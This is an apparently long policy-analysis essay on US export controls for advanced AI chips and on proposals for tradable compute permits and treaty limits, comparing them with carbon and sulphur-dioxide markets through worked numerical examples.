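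The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed the old one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, the small-order exception and the company authorisations. It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which officials consider likely routes for diversion, and for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

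The country ceilings are gone, and officials now decide on licences. Some of the old bias towards American firms remains. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients based in the United States need no licence for those first five countries, as long as there are monthly reports. A Malaysian company would need a licence to get the same chips for a site next door.

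### What a ceiling would have cost

The cost of a ceiling depends on how much worse the next-best location is. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, offer the most useful evidence, although they did not set out to evaluate the rule. They built a model for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that compares the returns on a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. (Phillips-Robins advised the US commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025, the period in which BIS wrote the rule.) In the model, an American data centre of this size is worth about $10 billion over its life. Various setbacks would reduce that value:

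| Change to the American data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opens a year and a half late | $877 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because the data centre would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A year's delay costs much less than twelve times that, because it postpones the income rather than eliminating it. Electricity takes less than 5% of revenue in the model's main case, so it matters less than many people assume.

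Equipment prices barely differ between countries, because a few companies supply the chips and servers to the whole world and shipping adds little to the price of a rack worth millions of dollars. A tariff is one of the few things that can make the same server much more expensive in one country than another. Equipment makes up 70% to 80% of the capital cost, so cheap land and labour can't change the total by much. If buildings, power systems and cooling make up the other 20%, a country where these cost 30% less would save an investor only 6%.

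The main remaining difference is speed. A project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The ranking of countries by value closely matches these times, with the UAE first, the United States second and Germany last.

Only two of the ten countries, the UAE and India, would have had a ceiling under the diffusion rule. A data centre in the UAE is worth about 3.5% more than one in the United States, so a company that had to build in Texas instead would have lost about $350 million on 100 megawatts. It could make up the difference with roughly 2% more revenue. India ranks fifth, behind the United States, so on these numbers a company that had to build in Texas instead of India because of the ceiling would have gained. Companies do build in India, presumably for reasons that a model of costs and timing does not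 capture, such as local customers and laws that keep data in the country.

The value of a unit of compute therefore seems to vary little from place to place, at least for the investor who owns the chips, so there would be very little to gain from trade. Linking A and B saved 450 when their prices were 30 and 90. If B's price had been only 3.5% above A's, with the same slopes, linking them would have saved about 0.14.

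That tiny figure should not be taken literally, because the model describes one more data centre rather than the movement of a whole industry. By December 2025, an OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 chips of the B200's generation on a little over 200 megawatts. At that rate, a capped country's entire ceiling would have used less than 50 megawatts, whereas Malaysia alone expected to have well over 1,000 megawatts suited to AI chips by 2027. If many such projects had moved to the United States, they would have joined the same queues for power. An extra year's wait would raise the projected loss on the UAE project from $350 million to about $890 million.

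Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, and their main ranking leaves out the war in Iran. A prolonged war would put the UAE 7.8% below the United States, and a ceiling there would then have cost investors nothing. The model also includes only the owner's returns. A capped country would lose jobs, tax revenue and some control over the systems its economy relies on, even if the owner did just as well elsewhere.

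The value of chips could differ more between users. A developer close to finishing a promising model might value another thousand chips at far more than the going rent, which the location model cannot show. Whether a ceiling at home would hurt that developer depends on whether it can use chips abroad.

### Renting compute across a border

A developer can rent chips in a foreign data centre, send its code and data over the internet and download the finished model. Suppose a country has reached its ceiling of 49,900 chips and one of its developers needs 10,000 more. If the developer rents them abroad, the country still has 49,900 chips on its soil, but its developers are using 59,900. This resembles the way power plants outside the north-eastern states' carbon cap replaced those inside it, except that renting chips abroad does not require a transmission line.

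How much renting chips abroad weakens a ceiling depends on the ceiling's purpose. A government that wants to keep chips away from smugglers may accept foreigners renting them in the United States. The diffusion rule put few limits on renting chips to run finished models and mainly restricted their use for advanced training. But if the purpose is to limit how much compute a country's developers use, counting the chips on its territory is the wrong measure, because it leaves out the chips they rent elsewhere.

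The controls on China had a gap for years, because Chinese companies could rent time abroad on chips they were barred from buying. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after BIS barred Chinese companies from buying the best ones. Data centres there rented computing time to Chinese customers, apparently within the law as BIS then enforced it. Some of the chips were probably smuggled onwards, so the amount of rental can't be inferred from imports alone. CSIS reported a forecast that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

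In response, the November 2026 rule restricts access by customer as well as by location. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre in any country will give a company based in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of twenty data centres. That might work for running finished models, but the chips in a large training run have to work together. The limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share a workload, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

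Enforcing this is harder than counting chips at a port, because a customer may rent through an intermediary or hide who owns it, and the customer can change from month to month while the chips stay in place. BIS therefore expects suppliers to keep records of data centres' ownership checks and to treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign. A data centre that already has its chips must get permission before it starts serving a restricted customer above the limit.

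BIS's legal power to do this is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control rentals.

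## Proposals for tradable compute permits

Under the diffusion rule, no country could sell the unused part of its ceiling. Three proposals from 2026 would let companies trade, though each caps something different. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February, proposes rationing the compute for the riskiest training runs. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) aims to save energy and help smaller companies by limiting the power companies use to answer customers' requests. It would not limit training.

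The most ambitious scheme is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The scheme's permits cover the production of new chips and robots.

| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
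| What is capped | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Power for running finished models | Production of AI chips and robots |
| Unit | Compute, weighted by risk | Power, for example one megawatt | Robots and chips |
| Who receives permits | Buyers at auction | Companies above a size threshold, free | The highest bidders |
| Who may trade | Developers | Companies in the scheme | Companies |
| At a border | Countries may accept each other's audits | Free allowances discourage moving abroad | Each country has its own cap |
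| Compliance | Random audits, rising penalties | Heavy penalties | Monitored industrial zones |

### Permits weighted by risk

In Christoph's scheme, a regulator uses compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, then caps the total compute available for them. Independent evaluations of a developer's safeguards feed into a risk multiplier, so that

permits needed = compute × risk multiplier.

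Christoph gives no numbers, so suppose that a permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP at a multiplier of 1 and sells for $1 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 150 permits at a multiplier of 1.5. If the developer improves its security and safeguards enough to lower the multiplier to 0.8, it needs only 80 permits and saves $70 million. A developer planning a run a tenth as large would save only $7 million from the same improvement, but might have to spend nearly as much on it as the larger developer. The scheme therefore gives the largest developers the strongest reason to invest in safety, which may be the right emphasis, but it also gives them a cost advantage.

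The multiplier also makes the cap on compute less certain. With 1,000 permits, developers could use 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP if all their multipliers were 0.8, but only about half as much if they were all 1.5. Damage-based ratios for sulphur dioxide would have created the same problem, because they can hold harm steady only by letting the number of tons vary.

Christoph favours regulating compute mainly because cloud companies already measure and bill it, whereas judging a model's capabilities is subjective. But the multiplier also depends on subjective judgement, and developers with tens of millions of dollars at stake would press evaluators for a low score. Christoph acknowledges the risk of gaming and compares the scheme to bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital against riskier loans.

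Developers could also split their work into runs that each stay below the threshold. A developer that didn't split its work might still stop a run just short of the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP and permits had to cover the whole run, going slightly over would cost about $100 million at a multiplier of 1. Charging only for compute above the threshold would remove that jump in cost.

Christoph suggests that groups of countries recognise each other's audits, so that developers would not have to repeat the same evaluation in each country. This would not link their permit markets, because a government could accept a foreign audit and still refuse foreign permits. Some of the auction revenue would pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them, which might persuade poorer countries to take part.

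### A limit on serving customers

Bornstein and Bedi leave training out of their proposal because they think a general cap on AI development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". The proposal instead covers inference, the computing that a finished model does to answer requests. They estimate that ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, at roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each, or about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. This is close to what they expect the largest training runs to need. Their energy figures imply that answering these prompts drew about 35 megawatts on average.

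Every company above a certain level of computing would receive free allowances each year, according to the formula

A = O × B × C.

O is the company's output, measured in FLOP, and B is a benchmark for power per FLOP. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator could raise for a company that uses clean energy or lower for one that has broken the rules. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years.

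This is essentially China's rule for power stations, applied to computing instead of electricity. Although it is called "cap-and-trade", it does not fix the total number of allowances, which doubles if every company doubles its computing.

Bornstein and Bedi nevertheless offer a proof that computing would fall. In their model, a company that uses x FLOP has an error rate of x^(−k), where k is above zero, so more computing makes its AI better. Each FLOP costs a. The company maximises

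−x^(−k) − a·x,

and stops when the benefit of one more FLOP has fallen to a, at x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Now suppose allowances trade at a price of b per FLOP. Each FLOP then costs a + b, because the company must either buy an allowance or give up the chance to sell one. The company stops at

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)),

which is lower whenever b is above zero. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, computing falls from 10 to about 7.1.

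The algebra is correct, but it assumes that allowances have a positive price. If every company in this example received enough allowances for 10 FLOP but wanted to use only 7.1, they would all try to sell and nobody would buy. The price would fall to zero and computing would return to 10. The theorem shows that a cap reduces computing if it binds, but not that this cap would bind.

The proof also assumes that each company's allowances are fixed in advance, but the formula gives more allowances to a company that computes more. This subsidises output, as in China's market. If the allocation follows current output and C is 1, a company at the benchmark still uses 10 FLOP. A company that needs 20% less power than the benchmark receives more allowances than it needs, and would compute about 15% more than without the scheme. Basing allowances on the average output of earlier years would delay this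 subsidy but not end it.

Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and think this will reduce total FLOP. But if the benchmark and the companies' power needs both fall by 10%, companies would still receive enough allowances for the same amount of computing. Power use would fall, which is Bornstein and Bedi's environmental aim, without any reduction in computing. Their model also leaves out the number of customers, although a chatbot with twice as many users needs about twice the computing to give answers of the same quality.

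Proponents hope that small, efficient companies will earn money by selling spare allowances. But a start-up below the size threshold would receive none, and companies above it would receive allowances in proportion to the computing they use, so most would go to the largest companies.

Bornstein and Bedi call it "AI leakage" when companies move abroad to avoid paying for allowances. They rely on free allocation to prevent it and do not propose a charge on AI services from outside the scheme. They would penalise companies heavily for exceeding their allowances, but do not explain how a regulator would measure the power each company used for inference.

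### Permits to build chips and robots

Plan A limits capacity before companies build it. The countries in the agreement confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors can monitor it, and cap their production of chips and robots. Companies bid for permits to build and can then trade them. Governments pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend".

These caps slow growth rather than reduce existing capacity, and production can still quadruple each year. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, instead describe a limit of one doubling a year. They may be referring to growth of the whole economy, which in the scenario is about 85% a year in 2032–33.

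By 2032 the American cap in the scenario is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

A robot permit in the scenario costs about $200,000. If companies bought all 80 million permits in one year, they would pay $16 trillion, roughly enough to give 340 million Americans the scenario's dividend of $45,000 each. The permits would therefore be one of the largest sources of government revenue ever created, and they would also slow AI.

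Larsen and colleagues recommend Plan A, but TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that follows the project, reports that they give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

Ordinary consumer chips could become a loophole in the cap if companies made enough of them. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, explains that if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, governments might require permits for those chips too. They could also have manufacturers redesign the chips to prevent AI training, and then allow unlimited production of the new versions.

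*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes a passage from Plan A that allows companies to trade permits freely but leaves unclear whether an American company could use a Chinese permit. If Chinese companies sold 10 million robot permits to American ones, the sale would not increase the total number of robots the two countries built, but more of them would be in the United States. A government that had accepted its cap partly for military reasons would probably forbid such sales.

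### Dividing the cap between the United States and China

Plan A has no obvious rule for setting each country's share. Dividing permits by population would give China about four times as many as the United States, while dividing them by existing computing power would favor the United States. In the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, China has only 1.12 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips, or about 6%, though another 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners, some of whom may be Chinese. Each government could argue that the rule that favors it is fair.

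The division of permits between countries would distribute a great deal of money, since 1% of the American robot cap is worth $160 billion at the scenario's prices. If permits could not cross the border, the division would also determine where companies built their robots and chips. A government with too few permits could not buy more from another country, as buyers could under Kyoto.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for revealing what AI developers are doing without providing a real procedure for deciding what to allow. In the scenario, a training practice is forbidden if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The criticism concerns training methods, but the same rule applied to compute caps would give little protection to a country whose rivals wanted to reduce its cap. China would have to weigh a promise of future permits against the risk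 of losing influence before it received them.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan assumes away conflicts between national interests. In the scenario, China puts data centres in Canada and the United States puts some in Mongolia, where each side could destroy the other's data centres if the agreement failed. Friedman thinks this could tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy data centres during a false alarm. He does not rule out cooperation, and accepts that large data centres and chip production are relatively easy to observe, but counting chips doesn't help two governments agree on how many each should have.

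### Permits as a tax on capital

Growiec and colleagues examine how Plan A's permits would affect inequality. In their model, once AI can perform every essential task, the physical capital it needs, such as chips and robots, becomes the main constraint on growth. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of that capital. Growiec and colleagues treat the permit scheme as a tax on capital combined with a basic income, because permits make the capital more expensive to build and the state shares the revenue equally.

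Suppose one person in a group of ten owns all the robots, which earn 100 a year. If the owner must spend half of that on permits and the state divides the revenue equally among all ten, the owner ends up with 55 and each of the others with 5. The income gap falls from 100 to 50, but the owner still has all the robots and would have good reason to lobby for a smaller dividend.

Growiec and colleagues contrast this with universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of capital that they could not sell. It would reduce inequality in ownership as well as in income. Permits, however, are harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax because companies have to pay before they build.

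The comparison with a tax applies only if the government sells the permits, since free permits, like those Bornstein and Bedi propose, raise no revenue for a dividend. A tax also lets companies build as much as they are willing to pay for, while a cap fixes the quantity and lets the price rise. For an agreement meant to slow AI down, the quantity matters more than the revenue. Growiec and colleagues' model cannot show this difference between a tax and a cap because it leaves out market behaviour.

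### Treaties with fixed limits

Several draft treaties would control AI without any market. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026 and found that four set numerical limits on computing. Teams led by Ananthi Al Ramiah, Aaron Scher and Andrea Miotti wrote three of these, and Anthony Aguirre wrote the fourth.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring required above |
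|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No separate limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The loosest bans allow training runs a thousand times larger than the strictest does. The two thresholds of 10²⁷ FLOP are close to the size that Bornstein and Bedi expected the largest runs to reach soon, while Scher and colleagues' limit would forbid runs far smaller than today's largest.

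These limits apply to each model separately, while a tradable cap applies to the total compute developers use. A ban above 10²⁵ FLOP lets any number of developers train below that level. A tradable cap of 10²⁷ FLOP could let a hundred developers train models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, or let one developer buy every permit and train a single model of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the main danger comes from the largest models, trade could direct all the permitted compute to the most dangerous use. A regulator could prevent this by also limiting the size of each run, though this would give up some of the gains from trade.

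Fixed limits and permits would both be difficult to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres of about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but that smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. A deliberately hidden data centre might escape detection even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would take about three days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, a month to perform 10²⁵ and eight years to perform 10²⁷. A hidden data centre of that size could therefore quickly break Scher and colleagues' limit, but would be of little use for breaking Aguirre's.

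Regulators would find new chips easier to monitor, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and the equipment to produce them. This favours Plan A's cap on production over Christoph's cap on training, since inspectors could start at the factories. But inspectors would still have to find existing chips, including up to about a million whose owners nobody has identified. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible, not whether governments would let inspectors in.

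A limit set in FLOP also becomes looser over time. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that regulators will have to lower their thresholds. If the compute required halved every year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three years would achieve as much as one of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP does now. Permit holders would object to a lower cap because they could lose money, as holders of saved sulphur dioxide allowances did when the rules changed.

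Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm". Two training runs of equal size could produce a weather model and one that is very good at breaking into computers. How much this matters depends on the harm a regulator wants to prevent. Power use is a fairly direct measure of the environmental burden that concerns Bornstein and Bedi, though that burden also depends on how the electricity is made. It is a much weaker indicator of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which is why Christoph needs the risk multiplier.

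### No known government scheme

As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted or formally proposed tradable quotas for AI training, although an early draft could easily have gone unnoticed. In their September 2026 survey, Growiec and colleagues discuss compute permits only as a proposal by Larsen and colleagues. TIMEWELL reports that the AI Futures Project published tentative ideas for domestic regulation in August and a one-page policy summary in September. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

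The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for "a healthy financial market for compute", modelled on commodity markets, where buyers can purchase goods immediately or agree a price for later delivery. Such a market would help researchers and companies get more computing power, while a permit market would make them compete for a limited amount.

Permit trading is also rare outside environmental policy. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, found isolated exceptions, such as taxi licences, airport landing slots and rights to develop land, and noted that governments had adopted few, if any, of the other proposals. A regulator can easily count taxis in a city or landings at an airport, but a permit for AI training would have to cover computing that a developer can divide among data centres or rent in another country.

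## Would quotas for training runs behave like emission permits?

No government has run a market in training permits, so nobody has observed how confining one to a single jurisdiction would affect it. Researchers have estimated who owns AI chips and who uses them, but the rest of the answer is inferred from the algebra of A and B and from the carbon and sulphur markets. The worked examples use invented numbers, and no study has tested their conclusions.

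### Buyers and sellers

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, counting chips in H100 equivalents. All five developers are American or American-owned.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
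| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

A market with these shares is about as concentrated as one with four and a half firms of equal size (one divided by the sum of the squared shares). China's carbon market, by comparison, has 3,680 participants. A market for final training runs would be even thinner, because the table includes compute used to answer customers' requests and run experiments. OpenAI used about half of its compute for customers in 2025 and most of its research compute for experiments in 2024.

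A small number of firms can still trade with each other, even when they are competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent one data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another from SpaceX, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers used less than half of the world's AI compute, so a scheme that covered all large computing jobs would include many other firms.

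Other traders may not hold most of the world's compute for long. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of it, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, they would have about 80% within five years.

A large developer might also buy permits to keep a competitor out. Suppose a newcomer would earn 100 from a batch of permits. The leading developer would earn only 60 from the same batch but would lose 70 in profit if the newcomer entered the market. The leader can therefore bid up to 130 and win, even though the newcomer would put the permits to more valuable use. A power company rarely has this motive, because its rivals can operate without any particular batch of carbon allowances. A limit on how many permits one company may hold would help, but it would also block some legitimate purchases.

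Outside the United States the problem is more basic. Each country's share depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of large AI computers, 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 5% |
| Ownership of AI chips, end of 2025 | over 70% | just over 5% | no figure |
| Power capacity of AI chips, 2026 | no figure | about 11% | about 5% |
| Projected power capacity, 2031 | just under 70% | about 15% | just over 5% |

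The location figures come from a database that covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The European share is from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). The ownership figures are from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and the American figure includes only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The last two rows are from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project. China's share is larger when measured by power because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work.

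By any of these measures, a country such as France or Canada would probably have one or two developers able to attempt a large run. If it had only one, that developer would have no one at home to trade permits with, and the quota would act as a cap on that company. A ban on trading permits across borders would therefore eliminate all of that country's gains from trade, whereas American developers could still trade with each other.

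### Runs that need a minimum size

Suppose two countries hold 6 permits each and a frontier run needs 10. If they can't trade permits across the border, neither can carry out the run. If they pool their permits, one can, with 2 left over. Dividing the compute market therefore limits the size of runs as well as raising costs. Emission permits don't limit size in this way, because a power company with 60% of the allowances it wants can run its plant for fewer hours.

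Suppose also that a permit used for small models is worth 1 and the frontier run is worth 30. Without trade, the two countries get 6 each, or 12 in total. Trade raises the total to 32, a gain of 20. The earlier formula would predict no gain, because it depends on the gap between stand-alone prices, which are both 1 here.

The two countries must also agree on how to divide the 20. The seller loses 4 by giving up 4 permits, while the buyer gains 24, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. A third country with 6 permits makes agreement harder, since 18 permits are still enough for only one run. If two of the countries agree to take 10 each, the third can offer one of them 12 and keep 8. The country left out can then make a better offer, and any other division can be upset in the same way. An auction in which developers bid for bundles of 10 would avoid the problem, but the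 governments would first have to put all their permits into it.

Europe's plans for public data centres come close to the example. Abecassis and colleagues expect five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip matched an H100 and ran at 40% of its top speed, one gigafactory would take almost ten months to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Four together would take about ten weeks. Newer chips would shorten both times.

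Abecassis and colleagues favour pooling because the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people in a country will use it. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers for it will cost $20.6 billion. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is possible by 2030 and would need tens of millions of H100s. These projections are for training without a cap, and a cap would presumably be meant to prevent runs of that size.

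The minimum size is less rigid than the example implies. Models generally improve gradually as developers add compute, so a run with 6 units produces a weaker but still useful model. The minimum is 10 mostly because of competition. Customers prefer the best model, so a developer with 6 units may earn little if a rival elsewhere has 10. If every country were limited to runs of 6, those runs would produce the best models available. A closed border therefore does the most damage to countries with small quotas when other countries have large ones.

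Developers could also save permits. A country that received 6 a year would have 12 in its second year, enough for the run. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace a frontier run would need 40 permits by then. Saving can replace trade only if a cap that covers the leading countries slows this growth.

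### What the risk depends on

A carbon cap limits the quantity that does the harm, so trading permits under the cap doesn't change its effect on the climate. Nobody knows which quantity a cap on AI would have to limit. Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best available measure for identifying models that need scrutiny, because it tends to rise with capability and a regulator can estimate it before training begins. But they also call it an "imperfect proxy for risk", so they recommend using it to decide which models to examine, and generally not which safeguards a developer must adopt.

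The two countries with 6 permits each show how much depends on the choice. One of them buys 4 permits from the other:

| If risk depends on | Before the sale | After the sale | Effect of trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 12 | 12 | None |
| The largest run | 6 | 10 | More risk |
| The number of runs of 5 or more | 2 | 1 | Less risk |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of each training run. In the example, a limit of 6 would leave neither country with a reason to buy, which would remove the whole gain of 20. The cost would fall mainly on the leading developers, the only ones able to use 10.

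The number of runs could matter if each developer might independently cause an accident. Two developers with a 2% chance each have almost a 4% chance of at least one accident, so concentrating the permits in one developer would nearly halve the risk. But concentration would worsen a danger that concerns Bornstein and Bedi, who ask what could restrain a few companies if only they could build very capable AI.

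Risk may depend above all on how careful the developer is. Suppose a unit of compute is worth 80 to each of two developers, and one of them spends 20 a unit on safeguards. The careful developer can pay at most 60 for a permit and the careless one can pay 80, so the careless one would get the compute in an ordinary market. Christoph's risk multiplier could reverse this. If the careless developer needed 1.5 permits per unit, it could pay at most 53 for each permit, while a careful developer that needed only 0.8 could pay 75.

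The same thing can happen across a border. If one government requires safeguards and another doesn't, linking their markets lets permits flow to the country with weaker rules, because compute is worth more to developers there. Confining trade to each country would block the safer sales along with the harmful ones, as with sulphur dioxide. Common safety rules would work better, and Britain's link with the EU required a similar alignment of emissions rules.

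### Selling permits to a rival

A country that sells compute permits may help a military or commercial rival get ahead, whereas Poland's security does not suffer when a German firm buys a Polish carbon allowance. In the earlier example, A and B have stand-alone prices of 30 and 90, and without rivalry A sells 15 permits, for a joint gain of 450. To include rivalry, suppose that each permit sold costs A's country a further 30 in lost position relative to B's.

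If A's government takes the loss into account, trade stops when the cost of another sale to A, including the 30, equals its value to B:

30 + x + 30 = 90 − 3x, which gives x = 7.5.

A's firms have no reason to stop there, because the lost position falls on the country and not on them.

| | No rivalry | Loss of 30, firms decide | Loss of 30, government intervenes | Loss of 60, government intervenes |
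|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits sold | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Saving from trade | 450 | 450 | 337.5 | 0 |
| Lost position | 0 | 450 | 225 | 0 |
| Joint gain | 450 | 0 | 112.5 | 0 |

If firms decide how much to trade, B gains 337.5 and A loses 337.5. A's government could avoid the loss by banning sales, but that would give up the possible joint gain of 112.5. A charge of 30 on each permit sold abroad would limit trade to 7.5 permits and leave A about 28 better off and B about 84 better off. Governments may still prefer a ban, since nobody can measure lost position well enough to set the charge.

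The United States has tried a charge of this kind on chips. According to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, by the corporate data company WireScreen, a 2026 policy allowed leading chips to be sold to China only if the US Treasury received 25% of the revenue. Critics argued that the charge was illegal. It also rose with the price of a chip rather than with the strategic harm of selling it.

The fall from 450 to 112.5 assumes that B gains nothing when A loses 30 by selling a permit. This may not hold, because position is relative and B might gain 30. B's government would then be willing to pay 30 more per permit. Trade would return to 15 permits, at a price of 75 instead of 45, and the joint gain would again be 450. Rivalry reduces the gains from trade only when the seller's country loses more than the buyer's gains, for example if the sale leads both countries to spend more on weapons or to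 rush their safety work.

Allies have less to lose than rivals do from selling permits to each other. In carbon markets, allies with similar economies often have similar prices, so linking them saves little. But pooling compute can be valuable even when prices are identical, as in the example with 6 permits each. A link among middle-sized allies might therefore be valuable even if their prices differ little, and it would probably be easier to agree on than one between the United States and China.

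Dividing the permits for chips and robots is another obstacle. Basing shares on how many each country already has would favour the United States for chips but China for robots, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the Plan A scenario. Each government would therefore want one rule for chips and the opposite rule for robots. That might let them trade concessions, but the review predicts that robots will be the hardest part of the deal and suggests leaving them for a later agreement.

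### Models that cross the border

A power plant outside the cap emits more carbon dioxide for every megawatt-hour it sends in, but a foreign developer can train a model once and sell it to any number of customers inside the border. Suppose a quota stops a domestic training run and customers switch to a foreign model that would have existed anyway. No extra training takes place abroad, so leakage measured in training compute is zero, even though people inside the border are using a model just as capable as the one the quota prevented.

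Open-weight models make switching especially easy because their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable chips can run a copy. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues reported that these models generally lagged the best closed ones by more than six months, but that some nearly matched them in certain capabilities after three. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged open models such as DeepSeek's to be "not too far behind in quality".

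This lag limits what a national quota can achieve. Suppose open models are six months behind the world's best closed ones. If a quota puts home developers three months behind, their models are still better than the open ones. If it puts them a year behind, their customers can use a free foreign model that is six months ahead of theirs. Once the delay exceeds six months, a stricter quota mostly hurts home developers without making the AI available at home less capable.

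A quota in the leading country might work better. Open developers learn from the leaders, so slowing the leaders could slow them too. Abecassis and colleagues also expect security agencies to press developers not to publish the most dangerous models, which would lengthen the lag. Neither effect would help a small country whose quota does not affect the frontier.

Chips also cross borders illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled. A country can also use more chips than it owns by renting them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents that includes smuggled chips and Western cloud services, compared with roughly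 a million in Epoch AI's ownership figures.

A government could respond with a border adjustment that requires developers to surrender permits for the compute used to train any model they sell domestically, wherever the training took place. The EU's AI Act already imposes obligations on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including foreign models sold in the EU, but it does not ration these models.

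Such a rule would have to avoid charging for the same run several times, because a single model, unlike a tonne of steel, can be sold in fifty countries. If a run used 100 units and permits cost 45 each, every country that charged for the whole run would collect 4,500. Ten such countries would together collect ten times what a home developer would pay for permits. They could instead divide the charge by sales, so that a country with a fifth of the model's revenue collected 900. Developers would then have an incentive to report sales as having been made in uncapped countries, and an open-weight model might have no sales on which to base the charge.

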